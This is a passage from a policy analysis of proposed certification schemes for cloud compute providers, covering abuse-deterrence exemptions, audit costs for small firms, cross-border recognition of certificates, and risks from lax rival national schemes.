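Industry groups offered an alternative. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, urged the department to build on the proposed exemption for providers with programmes to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) noted that providers might also have qualified through a consortium. It asked the department to specify the minimum contents of a programme, allow time for honest efforts to set one up and give providers a fair process before withdrawing an exemption. An industry certification scheme could have fitted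 into this part of the rule almost unchanged. But a programme to deter abuse is designed to detect bad behaviour, such as cyberattacks, and could miss a developer who secretly trains a model for someone else but otherwise behaves well. A future exemption of this kind should still require ownership checks on the largest customers.

Certification could also harm competition, apart from the antitrust risk when rivals share information, because large companies could write rules that small ones can't afford. A $300,000 audit would take 3% of a cloud company's revenue if it earns $10 million a year, but 0.006% if it earns $5 billion. Charging members by the number of chips they rent out would help, as would exempting providers too small to host a significant part of a training run. Any provider that meets the standard should be able to join on the same terms. Even so, some small companies may decide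 that large customers aren't worth the effort, which would leave more of that business to the hyperscalers.

### Recognition across borders

A provider with data centres in Finland, Japan and Malaysia will not want three audits of the same procedures. National accreditation bodies already have international agreements to accept certificates from assessors that their foreign counterparts have approved. A compute scheme could use these agreements, but they show only that an assessor is competent. Before accepting a foreign certificate, a chip seller or government would also need to know whether the assessor could see ownership records, run unannounced tests and report a failure without breaking local law.

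Countries might accept some parts of a certificate and not others. The chip count from a Malaysian site could be as reliable as one from Finland, while the ownership checks might need further review because company registries differ. Members should also recognise one another's penalties. Otherwise a provider that lost its mark in one country could get a new one elsewhere under the same management.

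Egan and Heim argue that common international standards would make oversight more effective and reduce the risk that the United States loses its lead because of strict rules. They also cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. This condition would apply even to providers whose own governments had no interest in the scheme. It would not work on providers that can get enough chips from other countries, and some governments would see it as American control over their industry.

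If a government takes no position, a provider there can still join by contract. But if the government forbids outside assessors to see customer files, no provider there can be honestly certified. China's restrictions on sending data to foreign authorities could have this effect. A company with sites in such a country should be able to certify its other data centres, but the register must list the excluded sites clearly, and the company should not be able to move a certified customer's job to one of them without telling the monitoring body.

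A government that rejects the scheme could also launch its own, with easier checks and a similar-looking mark. Ship owners have long registered vessels in countries with lighter rules, and cloud companies could do the same with data centres. Chip sellers and lenders could protect themselves by accepting a foreign mark only if outside assessors are allowed to send test customers to the providers that hold it.
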